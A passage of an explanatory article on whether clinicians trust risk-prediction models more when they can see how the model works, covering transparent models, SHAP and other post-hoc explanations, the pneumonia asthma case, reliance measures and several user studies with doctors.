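# Do clinicians trust risk predictions more when they can see the model? What user studies show

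## What does it mean for a clinician to see a risk model?

A clinical risk model is a formula or program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death in hospital, deterioration on the ward or an undiagnosed cancer. Doctors have used such models for decades. APACHE estimates the risk of dying in hospital, and EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying from heart surgery. QCancer estimates the chance that a patient has cancer, and British general practitioners (GPs) can have it in their record software. The older models are mostly short formulas. Many newer ones come from machine learning, in which a program fits a pattern to data from thousands of past patients, and the resulting model can be too complex for anyone to read.

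Many risk models never reach routine practice. *Visualizing Risk Prediction Models*, a 2015 paper, attributes this partly to awkward software and partly to credibility, since clinicians may want to understand how a model arrives at its estimate before they act on it. Many people now believe that doctors and nurses will trust a model more, and use it better, once they can see how it works. Researchers can test this by showing some clinicians the model's workings and others only its output. The results depend a good deal on what the clinicians saw and what the researchers counted as trust.

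### One prediction, six displays

A hypothetical model uses four yes-or-no inputs to estimate the risk that a patient admitted with a serious infection will die within 30 days. It is a logistic regression, the most common type of risk model, so it adds up numbers on a log-odds scale and converts the sum to a probability. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, and a risk of 10% to about −2.2. Each extra point of log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

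| Input | Log-odds | Odds multiplied by | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept (starting value) | −4.0 | | −4.0 |
| Age 75 or over | +0.7 | 2.0 | +0.7 |
| Fast breathing | +1.1 | 3.0 | +1.1 |
| High lactate (a blood test) | +0.9 | 2.5 | +0.9 |
| Low blood pressure | +0.8 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Sum | | | −1.3 |

The patient in the last column is old, breathes fast and has high lactate, but has normal blood pressure. The sum converts to a risk like this:

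$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-1.3)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{1.3}} \approx 0.21$$

A patient with none of the four findings has a risk of about 2%, and a patient with all four has a risk of about 38%. The coefficient table is the entire model, so anyone who has it can reproduce every prediction and see what the model leaves out, such as kidney function. A 2019 methods review, *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, calls it imperative that developers publish the coefficients and intercept, because nobody else can apply the model without them.

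Busy clinicians seldom add decimals, so developers often turn the coefficients into a **points score**. The 2014 review *External validation of multivariable prediction models* examined 120 models, of which the original articles presented 62 as simplified scores, 42 as regression formulas and 10 as nomograms, which are printed scales for adding up by eye. Rounded to whole numbers, every coefficient in the invented model becomes 1 point. The patient scores 3 out of 4, and a lookup line gives the risk: 2% for 0 points, 4% for 1, 10% for 2, 20% for 3 and 38% for 4. Rounding loses some accuracy, because any three findings now give a risk of 20%, whereas the full formula gives 17% to 23% depending on which three. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Rudin (2018) prefers algorithms that search for good whole-number scores from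 the start, since rounding afterwards tends to produce worse models.

A **short tree** sorts patients one question at a time. To draw one for the same hospital, suppose 40% of its infection patients are 75 or over, 30% breathe fast, 20% have high lactate and 10% have low blood pressure, and that these findings occur independently.

```
Fast breathing?
 ├─ no  → 4%
 └─ yes → High lactate?
           ├─ no  → 8%
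           └─ yes → Age 75 or over?
                     ├─ no  → 13%
                     └─ yes → 23%
```

The tree gives the patient a risk of 23%, slightly above the formula's 21%, because its last branch pools people with normal blood pressure and a few with low blood pressure. A reader can't tell from the drawing whether the tree is the hospital's risk model or a description of it. If the hospital uses the tree itself to produce its risks, the tree is a *transparent model*, a risk model simple enough for a clinician to see in full. If the hospital uses the regression and somebody draws the tree afterwards to describe it, the tree is a *post-hoc explanation*, a description that comes from a separate method and may only approximate what the model did.

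An **attribution** assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to one patient's prediction, usually shown as a bar chart. The most common method is SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) defines a SHAP value as the change in the model's expected prediction once the value of that input is known. In complicated models, this change depends on the order in which inputs are added, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. In the invented model, the order makes no difference, and the SHAP value is the coefficient times the difference between this patient's value for the input and the average patient's. For age, that is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4), or +0.42.

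```
Average patient          −3.13   (about 4%)
Fast breathing           +0.77   ████████
High lactate             +0.72   ███████
Age 75 or over           +0.42   ████
Normal blood pressure    −0.08   ▌ (lowers risk)
This patient             −1.30   (about 21%)
```

These bars differ from the coefficients because they are measured against a comparison patient. The bar for age is 0.42 rather than 0.7 because many of the hospital's patients are old anyway, and normal blood pressure now counts slightly toward lower risk. A different comparison patient would change the bars again without changing the model or the prediction.

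Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) built explanations for QCancer in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*. For one fictitious patient, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with trouble swallowing, QCancer predicted a 31.9% risk of cancer of the gullet or stomach. Besides a SHAP chart, they tried a simpler method called occlusion, which resets one input at a time to the value for a healthy 40-year-old non-smoker and records how far the risk falls. Resetting trouble swallowing lowered the risk by 30.8 percentage points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3. These figures add up to about 111 points, far more than the 31.9% risk, because each measures the effect of one input in the presence of all the others, so the effects overlap. A reader who treats them as shares of the total risk will misunderstand them.

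A **counterfactual** describes a small change to the inputs that would have reversed the result. Suppose the invented hospital sends an alert at a risk of 15%. If this patient's lactate had been normal, the risk would have been 10% and no alert would have gone out. Slower breathing would also have prevented the alert, by lowering the risk to 8%, and so would an age under 75, by lowering it to 12%. The change in age is the smallest of the three on the log-odds scale, but no treatment can bring it about. Since all three counterfactuals are true, someone has to choose which ones to show the clinician.

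An **if-then rule** states conditions that guarantee the model's result. For this patient, the rule is that the model triggers an alert if someone is 75 or over, breathes fast and has high lactate, whatever their blood pressure. The risk is 21% with normal blood pressure and 38% with low, both above the alert threshold. The age condition is necessary because fast breathing and high lactate alone give a risk of only 12%, which is below the threshold. The rule is exact, but it doesn't show how much each finding contributes or how close the patient is to the threshold.

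Against all six stands the *bare prediction*, the figure of 21% and nothing else.

### Risk curves and the asthma fault

Yes-or-no inputs are crude. In the invented model a patient's log-odds jump by 0.7 on their 75th birthday and never move again. An additive model replaces each coefficient with a *risk curve*, a graph of how one input raises or lowers the predicted risk over its whole range:

$$\text{log-odds} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

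Here β₀ is the starting value and each *f* is one curve. To get a prediction, a reader finds the patient's value on every graph, reads off the heights and adds them up.

The best-known medical example is the pneumonia model in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues published in 2015. They fitted it to the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died, using 46 facts about each patient. The model's curve for age is flat at −0.27 up to 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86, so an 86-year-old's predicted odds of dying are nearly twice those of a 40-year-old who is otherwise the same. The model also has ten terms for pairs of inputs, which are shown as coloured maps. Making the model readable did not make it less accurate. The chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived was 0.857 for this model, 0.846 for a random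 forest (a collection of decision trees too large for anyone to read) and 0.843 for plain logistic regression.

Asthma was one of the model's 46 inputs, and its graph showed that having asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. The same pattern had appeared in the mid-1990s, when a large American project compared methods for deciding which pneumonia patients needed a hospital bed. Neural networks were the most accurate, by a wide margin on one of the datasets. But another program, which wrote its findings as readable rules, had produced the rule that asthma means lower risk. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma who came in with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A model used to choose whom to send home, however, would have sent home patients who survived because they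 were treated in hospital.

The project's researchers reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same thing. They knew several ways to fix that fault, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. So they chose logistic regression, where a wrong weight is easy to see and change.

Two decades later, the risk curves again showed asthma appearing to protect patients. Doctors could spot the fault because an additive model shows nearly all of asthma's effect in one graph, which they can compare with what they know about the disease. In a neural network, that effect is spread across many weights and can depend on anything else recorded about the patient. Caruana and colleagues could fix the fault by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. In the other graphs, they found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also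 appeared to protect patients, which the 1990s project had missed. An odd curve for heart rate came from how the hospitals had recorded the data, with every value between 40 and 120 entered as zero.

An accuracy test would not have caught the asthma fault, because the test patients had received the same intensive treatment as the patients the model learned from. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports a new analysis of pneumonia records from 1989. In that analysis, a history of asthma lowered the modelled odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18% and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. These effects did not depend on the type of model, so choosing a different type does not remove the fault either.

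The asthma case is strong evidence that an open model can reveal a dangerous error, but weaker evidence about clinicians in general. The graph showed only the pattern, and people who knew how hospitals treat asthma supplied the reason for it. The model's developers read the curves and had time to study them, so the case doesn't show how well practising doctors read such curves.

### The whole model, one prediction, or the evidence behind it

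The same researchers built a second additive model to predict the risk that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. It had 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. All of them were in principle open to view, but there were too many for anyone to look through, so a clinician could only examine the model one prediction at a time. The researchers took three patients and showed the six graphs that added most to each one's risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four graphs were all for counts of earlier hospital stays, of which there were 40 in total.

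So a clinician can see the whole model without seeing the reasons for one prediction, and vice versa. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, use the usual technical terms for these, global and local explanation. The coefficient table, the points score and the full set of risk curves are global, while the bar chart and the counterfactual are local. A global explanation lets a hospital find something like the asthma fault before using the model on any patient. A local explanation can show the doctor at the bedside that fast breathing contributes 1.1 to the log-odds, when the doctor can see that the patient is breathing fast out of panic.

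A clinician can also learn *how the developers built and tested the model* without seeing how it works. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave half of their 157 GPs a short text about a cancer calculator. It explained that the model came from a study of 2.5 million British patients, what its percentages meant, and that in a separate large group it had told patients with cancer from patients without it about 90% of the time. A GP who reads this still doesn't know why a particular patient's risk came out at 30%, but has some basis for deciding how much weight to give the calculator in general and whether the patients studied resemble their own.

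Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to follow or if a company keeps it secret. By her definition, the four-line infection model would be a black box if its owner refused to publish the table. Clinicians would then need the owner's permission to see the model, but they wouldn't need an explanation method to understand it.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

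"Trust" is as vague a word as "see". The simplest way to measure it is to ask clinicians, usually with a rating scale, which gives their *stated trust*. *Reliance* is how far their judgements or decisions move toward the model's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review how researchers measure the two and explain why they can differ. They note that people may express high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them, and may have to rely on a system they distrust.

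How much people say they would rely on a system can differ greatly from how much they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which studied advice from a language model rather than a clinical risk model, reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they would rely on the system and how often they followed it. Squaring that correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the ratings accounted for, about 18%. The ratings were even more weakly correlated with people's use of the explanations, at 0.26.

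When the output is a number, the usual measure of reliance is the *weight of advice*. The clinician gives an estimate, then sees the model's estimate, then gives a final one:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a doctor first estimates a patient's risk at 10%, sees the model's estimate of 30% and settles on 20%, the doctor has moved 10 of a possible 20 points, which gives a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the model and 1 if the doctor adopts its estimate. Researchers usually cap values outside that range at 0 or 1, and they have to drop cases in which the doctor's first estimate equals the model's, because the formula would divide by zero.

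Averages of this number can mislead. Pálfi and colleagues found a mean weight of 0.54 among their GPs, but only 12% of the answers fell near the middle. The GPs kept their original estimate in 29% of their answers and adopted the model's figure in 27%.

A more serious limit is that a high weight of advice is good only if the advice is. *Calibrated reliance* means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is *over-reliance*, and rejecting it when it is right is *under-reliance*. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed a way to measure this, which has since become common and which looks only at cases where the person's first decision and the model's advice differ. The reason for that restriction, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains, is that when the two agree from the start nobody can tell whether the person relied on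 the model or on their own judgement. *Cases of disagreement* then yield two rates, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) writes out as fractions. In plain words they are:

$$\text{switching rate} = \frac{\text{wrong at first, model right, person switches}}{\text{all cases wrong at first, model right}}$$

$$\text{holding rate} = \frac{\text{right at first, model wrong, person holds}}{\text{all cases right at first, model wrong}}$$

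Researchers call the switching rate relative AI reliance and the holding rate relative self-reliance. Suppose a doctor decides on 100 written cases whether a patient needs intensive care, and at first disagrees with the model on 40. The model is right in 25 of those and the doctor in 15. The doctor switches to the model's answer in 20 of the 25, a switching rate of 0.8, and keeps the original answer in 6 of the 15, a holding rate of 0.4. That makes 26 correct decisions out of 40. A colleague who always followed the model would have a switching rate of 1 and a holding rate of 0, and would get 25 right. The two doctors are almost equally accurate, but only the first catches any of the model's errors. An explanation can therefore increase stated trust and reliance, and even improve accuracy slightly, while making clinicians worse at noticing the model's mistakes.

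Both rates are hard to measure for risk models because they require a right answer, and a single probability does not have one. A patient with a predicted risk of 21% who goes home well does not prove the model wrong. Experimenters therefore ask for a yes-or-no decision on cases with a known or agreed answer, or deliberately include a prediction that is clearly faulty. They also need the clinician to decide before seeing the model's output, but on a real ward the score may already be on the screen. Most experience with these measures comes from outside medicine. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 tested lay people or online workers.

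### What the two sides expect

The studies of clinicians bear on a dispute between two main parties who both distrust post-hoc explanations but disagree about what should replace them. Rudin wants transparent models. She argues mainly that an explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because if it matched the model everywhere it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misleads the other 10%, and the user does not know when. It can also match the predictions and still give false reasons. Her example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal record. Since both correlate with race in the data, someone could build an accurate "explanation" based on race, which the model never used. She denies that simpler models are usually less accurate when the data are structured and the inputs meaningful, as they are in most risk models.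 She also argues that only someone who can see which factors a model includes can tell how far to adjust its figure for one it leaves out, as a clinician may need to do at the bedside. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision without proof that no interpretable model comes close to its accuracy.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods give doctors and patients false hope, and that hospitals should rely on thorough testing instead. As Cinà and colleagues report the argument, explanations can help in studying how a model behaves in general but fail for the individual patient, because the user cannot reliably judge whether a given explanation makes sense and falls back on intuition. *To explain or not to explain*, a 2022 paper on decision support, lists related doubts,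 including that clinicians care more about proven performance than about reasons, that they may mistake a correlation for a cause, and that explanations might make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) disputes the charge that such explanations are of little use because they are approximations. Cinà and colleagues argue that Ghassemi's point about individual patients applies much more to images than to records. A doctor can check and weigh a highlighted glucose value, whereas a highlighted patch of an X-ray doesn't show what in that patch affected the prediction. They agree with Rudin that a simple transparent model is preferable wherever one is adequate.

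If Rudin is right, doctors who can see a whole model should stick with their own judgment more often when the model has missed something, and still switch to its answer just as often when it is right. If Ghassemi and colleagues are right, doctors who see a bar chart beside one patient's risk should stick with their own judgment no more often when the model has missed something, and perhaps less often, even if they say they like having the chart.

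## Do clinicians say they trust a model more when it is explained?

Most clinicians prefer a prediction with an explanation to one without. Whether they say they trust the model more depends on how researchers word the question. Few researchers have asked clinicians how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

### Understanding and trust go together

In a 2020 vignette study, *Physician understanding, explainability, and trust in a hypothetical machine learning risk calculator*, Diprose and colleagues gave physicians a written description of a patient who might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. An invented calculator estimated the risk and recommended what to do, such as sending the patient home. Each physician saw the calculator's prediction alone and with each of two different post-hoc explanations. The physicians rated how well they understood each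 output, how well they could explain it to a patient and whether they would act on it. *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of software for diagnosing rare diseases, points out that the intention to act stood in for trust.

The survey went to 1,315 physicians, and 170 completed it. Those who understood an output better were also more likely to say that they could explain it to a patient and that they would follow it. Most physicians (88%) preferred an output with an explanation to one without. But the two explanations did not differ in how much they changed what physicians intended to do.

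These links between ratings don't show that explanations create trust. An explanation may well help a physician understand an output and therefore trust it. But a physician who is comfortable with statistics may give high ratings whatever the display, and one who already plans to follow the calculator may be more willing to say that its output makes sense. The 13% who replied may also have been more enthusiastic about machine learning than the physicians who didn't.

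### Three explanations of one model

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) asked 39 nurses and physicians directly about trust. The participants worked in intensive care and hospital medicine at two American university health systems. The model, a neural network trained on 284,302 admissions, estimates how likely a ward patient is to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 55 facts and measurements recorded at various points during the patient's stay. All the explanations were post-hoc.

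The researchers took five real records that the model placed in the top 5% for risk and altered some readings to raise the risk further. A physician on the team checked that the resulting patients were realistic and looked seriously ill. For each patient, participants learned that the model had flagged a high risk, read a table of 13 measurements and listed the five they thought best showed the danger. Then they saw three explanations, one at a time, in random order.

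The attribution chart showed each measurement over time, with red bars showing how much each reading mattered to the prediction. The counterfactual used similar graphs, with a dotted line showing the readings that would have taken the patient out of the top 5%, such as a slower pulse and a higher blood pressure. The rule listed conditions in words. In one example, the conditions were a lactate above 1.4 about 20 hours after admission, then extra oxygen, more than 20 breaths a minute and a pulse above 92 about five hours later. Together these would probably have kept the patient in the top 5% whatever the other readings were.

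After each explanation, participants could revise their list of five. They also rated how much they agreed that the explanation had increased their trust in the model's predictions, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with 0 as neutral. After the last patient, they answered the same question about each type of explanation in general, and some added comments.

| Type of explanation | "Increased my trust", after each patient | "Increased my trust", at the end | Positive comments | Negative comments |
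|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | +0.54 | +0.74 | 15 | 5 |
| Counterfactual | +0.37 | +0.46 | 4 | 15 |
| If-then rule | +0.30 | +0.41 | 5 | 12 |

Every average is a little above zero. The +0.54 for attributions is about halfway between neutral and "agree somewhat". Attributions were rated highest both after each patient and at the end. After Brown and colleagues adjusted for the patient, the order of the explanations and the participant's background, attributions scored 0.17 points higher than counterfactuals and 0.21 higher than rules in the ratings after each patient. In the ratings at the end, they scored 0.24 higher than both, but this difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.059).

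The study had no group that saw the model's alert without an explanation. People tend to agree with statements that researchers put to them, and someone who has just read an explanation can easily agree that it increased their trust without knowing how much they would have trusted the alert alone. On average, participants agreed that counterfactuals had increased their trust, but their comments give a reason to doubt this. Of the 23 people who commented on counterfactuals, 15 were negative and only 4 were positive.

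A habit of agreeing would raise the ratings for all three types, so it casts less doubt on the finding that attributions came first. But the set-up favoured attributions in other ways. The attribution charts showed 5.6 measurements on average, and the counterfactuals 3.8. Participants also had to name the five most important measurements, and an attribution chart nearly gives that list. This may be why attributions changed the most places in participants' lists, an average of 0.81 out of five, compared with 0.68 for rules and 0.54 for counterfactuals.

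All five patients looked seriously ill and the model flagged all five, so trusting it more was always reasonable. The study therefore can't show whether an explanation would have raised trust in a false alarm just as much.

One result bears on whether understanding leads to trust or trust leads to claims of understanding, which Diprose's survey left open. Before seeing any patient, participants rated their trust in clinical machine-learning models in general, and the average was +0.51. Each extra point of initial trust was associated with an extra 0.34 points when they later rated how well they understood the explanations (P = 0.047). This is weak evidence that some clinicians report understanding an explanation partly because they already trusted such models.

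Physicians valued explanations more than nurses did. On the same scale, nurses rated the importance of explanations at 1.0 both before and after the five patients. Physicians' ratings rose from 1.50 to 1.89, close to the maximum (P = 0.017). Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians can use the reasons for an alert when they choose a diagnosis or treatment, whereas nurses more often follow a set protocol, which the reasons are less likely to change. The two professions did not differ significantly in how much they said the explanations had increased their trust.

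Most participants preferred short displays. Thirty of the 39 preferred a chart of the few most important measurements to a chart of all of them, and 32 of 38 preferred a short rule to a complete one. Only 18 wanted to see more than one type of explanation together. A short display of a neural network this size has to leave out most of the model. A points score with four or five items could be shown in full just as briefly, but Brown and colleagues did not test one.

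### Asking the same questions with and without an explanation

Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, asked 23 health professionals who worked with cancer patients with COVID-19 about both an unexplained model and an explained one. The model, CORONET, helps clinicians decide whether to admit these patients to hospital. It is a random forest of more than 100 decision trees that scores each patient from 0 to 3. It recommends sending the patient home if the score is below 1.0 and admitting them if it is above, and a score over 2.3 warns of severe illness.

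Participants first decided whether to admit five invented patients, helped only by the recommendation and the score on a coloured bar, and answered questions about the tool. For the next five patients, they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot that placed the patient among all the patients in the model's training data, with their real outcomes. They then answered the same questions. The questions were about the tool rather than the explanation, so they did not prompt participants to say that the explanation had helped.

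Beforehand, 20 of the 23 had said they wanted to know which factors contributed to a recommendation. Those who felt this most strongly also tended to find the bare score less helpful for making safe decisions (a correlation of −0.65). When the SHAP chart arrived, 18 found it easy to interpret, and 15 said it helped persuade them to accept or reject the recommendation. Yet the group's ratings of trust, satisfaction and understanding did not change significantly. Some people's answers went up and others' went down:

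| With the explanation, participants reported | More | The same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the tool | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| Help in making safe decisions | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| Reassurance when the tool agreed with them | 22% | 43% | 35% |
| Help when they were unsure what to do | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| Understanding of why the tool gives wrong recommendations | 26% | 57% | 17% |

The biggest gain was in help with uncertain cases, and even that fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.056). More people lost reassurance than gained it. Wysocki and colleagues suspect that the chart sometimes showed reasons that differed from the clinician's own, which would make the tool's agreement less comforting. If so, a fall in trust is not necessarily a failure, because a doctor ought to trust a model less after learning that it reached the right answer for a strange reason, as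 the pneumonia model might have done for a patient with asthma.

The explanation may also have left out something participants wanted, because CORONET does not report how uncertain its recommendations are. Before the test, 22 of the 23 participants agreed that they would want to know this, and 10 agreed strongly, more than for any other item. They were much less interested in the mathematics behind the model.

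With only 23 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate rise in trust. The explained cases always came second, when participants knew the tool better and may have been losing interest. Nine participants finished the questionnaire in under 15 minutes, although it was designed to take half an hour. On three questions, 57% to 74% had already answered positively about the score without an explanation, which left limited room for improvement.

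The explanation did not change participants' ratings, but it may have affected how they made decisions. When they agreed with the tool, they took a median of 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 seconds without it. Wysocki and colleagues think this may be a sign of over-reliance, though practice could also have made people faster. When participants disagreed with the tool, they took longer with the explanation (84 seconds compared with 61), but this difference could be due to chance.

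Each set of five also included one patient whom the tool wrongly recommended sending home. CORONET considers only the severity of COVID-19, and these two patients needed to be admitted for problems related to recent chemotherapy. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong advice when they saw only the score, and 11 did when they saw the explanation. The two patients had different problems, so the explanation may not have caused the drop.

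Clinicians reported more trust with explanations in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, in which 63 surgeons and physicians judged written cases about blood products for patients awaiting surgery. Their trust ratings were lowest when they saw only the system's result, higher with a SHAP chart added, and highest when a written clinical explanation came with the chart. Clinicians may get more from a chart when someone has put it into medical terms. Rosenbacke, in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (2024), found that explanations raised trust in some earlier studies and lowered it in others.

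Clinicians' preferences are more one-sided than their trust ratings. Yesmin, Shirmin and Bristy (2026), in *Bridging the Trust Gap*, showed 14 clinicians in Bangladesh three cases from maternal care. For each case, the clinicians chose between a bare risk score, a SHAP explanation, and a SHAP explanation with written rules. Of the 42 choices, 30 went to the combination, 10 to SHAP alone and 2 to the bare score. Asked whether they would trust the explanations in practice, the clinicians answered yes 55% of the time, "maybe" 31% and no 14%. Yesmin and colleagues don't report these answers separately for each display, so it is unclear whether the clinicians trusted the explained versions more than the bare score. All 14 had less than five years' experience, and they rated the clarity of what they saw at about 3 out of 5.

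The Bangladesh study also gives a reason not to read too much into a preference, since clinicians can like a display without using it to check the model. The input that ranked first in its SHAP analysis was a score for access to health care in each region, which the researchers had created from public statistics and added to the dataset. The clinicians pointed out several things missing from the model, including the stage of the pregnancy and complications in earlier ones, but the paper reports no comment that questioned this score.

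### When an explanation costs accuracy

None of these studies asked clinicians to give anything up in exchange for an explanation. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* about the 88% in Diprose's survey, where physicians could choose an explained output without losing any accuracy. Few people would refuse an explanation on those terms.

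A discrete choice experiment can put a price on it. Researchers describe imaginary products that differ in several features, such as accuracy, speed and whether the system explains itself, and ask people to choose between them. After many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much each feature adds to a product's appeal, which economists call its utility. The relative importance of a feature is the gap in utility between its best and worst levels, as a share of the gaps for all the features:

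$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{utility gap for this feature}}{\text{sum of the utility gaps for all features}}$$

A finding that accuracy matters most depends on the range of accuracy that people had to choose from. Suppose that going from the worst accuracy to the best adds 1.2 units of utility, an explanation adds 0.6 and greater speed adds 0.2. The relative importance of accuracy is then 60% (1.2 of 2.0), that of an explanation 30% and that of speed 10%. If the researchers had offered only half that range of accuracy, it might have added only 0.6 units, and accuracy and explanation would have tied at 43%.

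Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (2026), reviewed 27 studies of this kind, seven of which included health professionals. Only three of the seven gave clinicians a choice that involved both explainability and effectiveness, the category that covers accuracy. Hendrix and colleagues ran two of these, surveying 91 American primary care providers about AI for breast cancer screening in 2021 and 66 radiologists about AI for breast imaging in 2022. Lewandowska and colleagues ran the third, surveying 82 radiotherapy professionals in Australia in 2025. Effectiveness mattered most to clinicians in all three. Explainability never came last, so clinicians seem to have put some value on it, but less than on good performance.

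All three studies concern breast imaging or radiotherapy, and the results may not carry over to risk models. A radiologist can form an independent opinion from the same image the software used, but a doctor can't directly observe a 21% risk of death by examining a patient.

Three other studies in the review asked clinicians about decision support, which is closer to a risk model, but none included explainability as a feature. Clinicians in these studies did not always value effectiveness most. For 362 clinicians in Ghana, it was the least important feature, and how they interacted with the tool was the most important. For 114 German physicians, response time mattered most. The review, by Zhang and colleagues, covers literature up to March 2026 and contains no study that measured how much accuracy clinicians would give up for an explained risk model.

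Better evidence on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation comes from lay people. Van der Veer and colleagues studied two citizens' juries in England, each with 18 members of the public who heard expert witnesses and debated for five days. The jurors considered three systems. One was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully, one matched the expert and gave a partial explanation, and one beat the expert but gave no explanation. Of the 36 jurors, 31 chose the most accurate system for diagnosing strokes, and 33 chose it for matching donated kidneys to patients. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came out.

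The same jurors put more weight on explanations outside medicine. For criminal justice, only 8 of the 36 chose the most accurate system, and 15 chose the fully explained one.

The jurors also answered differently when getting an explanation involved a trade-off. In the kidney scenario, 13 of the 36 said it was fairly or very important for a person to receive an explanation, but only 3 chose a system that would give one. Some of the 88% of physicians who preferred an explained output in Diprose's survey might also have chosen differently if faced with a trade-off. However, clinicians may be less willing than patients to give up explanations, because they have to decide when to overrule the system and are responsible for the result.

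The jurors faced a steep trade-off because the organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choice clear, not to match real systems. With risk models, the loss of accuracy is often smaller. A SHAP chart doesn't reduce accuracy, because it leaves the prediction unchanged. A transparent model may also lose little or no accuracy, as with the pneumonia model. Clinicians have to choose between accuracy and seeing the whole model only when every transparent model predicts less well than the best black box.

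## Can doctors read a model correctly when it is laid open?

Clinicians can find the faults in an open model only if they read it correctly. In the pneumonia case, the people who spotted the asthma fault had built the model and had time to study its graphs. Only a few researchers have tested other readers, mostly in small groups. In these tests, doctors read most values off a graph correctly but disagreed about which graphs belonged in the model. Medical students could usually name the most important factor in an explanation, but most could not say what its percentage meant.

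### Reading risk curves

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) asked twelve doctors to review parts of an additive model like the one for pneumonia. All worked in anaesthesia, intensive care and pain medicine at University Hospital Münster in Germany. Four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents, still training in their specialty.

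The model estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of dying in hospital from data collected in the first 48 hours. The researchers trained it on 14,681 stays at a Boston hospital. Its 34 inputs are the averages and standard deviations of 17 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH. The standard deviation shows how much a measurement fluctuated. Each input has its own risk curve. The model also has 34 terms that each combine two inputs and appear as coloured maps.

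After a ten-minute training video, each doctor worked through four curves and four maps. Two doctors and a machine-learning researcher had chosen these eight graphs so that half fitted medical knowledge and half contradicted it. For each graph, participants read off the risk for a given value and found a value that gave a certain risk. They then judged three to five statements about the graph, such as, for the breathing rate curve, that 35 breaths a minute carried a lower risk than 30. They also decided whether to keep the graph in the model and rated how certain they were that they understood it.

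| Doctors | Values read correctly | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific background (4) | 89% | 82% |
| Specialists (4) | 100% | 89% |
| Residents (4) | 84% | 78% |
| All (12) | 91% | 83% |

Most of the misread values were small slips, such as rounding errors or reading the risk from the neighbouring step of the curve. The statements were harder because the doctors had to understand the shape of the whole graph. They scored 83% on these, which means each doctor got about 5 of the 30 wrong on average. Guessing alone would give 50%, and a doctor who understood two-thirds of the statements and guessed the rest would score about 83%.

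The doctors were nonetheless confident, with a median rating of "certain", the second-highest of seven levels. The four with a scientific background were the most certain, although the specialists made fewer mistakes. Hegselmann and colleagues warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand such graphs.

Some of the difficulty came from how the software drew the graphs. Several comments praised straight-line relationships, while seven complained of risks that jumped up and down with small changes in the input. The software had divided inputs into as many as 256 steps, some too narrow to see. Fewer steps would give smoother curves. The maps were about as readable as the curves. The doctors also did about as well on graphs that contradicted medical knowledge as on graphs that fitted it, which suggests that they read the graphs without relying on what they expected to see.

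### Which curves belong in the model?

Hegselmann and colleagues favour transparent models partly because they could save doctors time. Clinicians are often too busy to check an explanation for every patient. With a transparent model, they could instead check all the graphs once, remove any that look wrong, and then use the predictions without checking each one. Caruana and colleagues proposed handling the asthma graph in much the same way. But this works only if doctors can agree on which graphs are wrong.

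In Münster they did not agree. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often people disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

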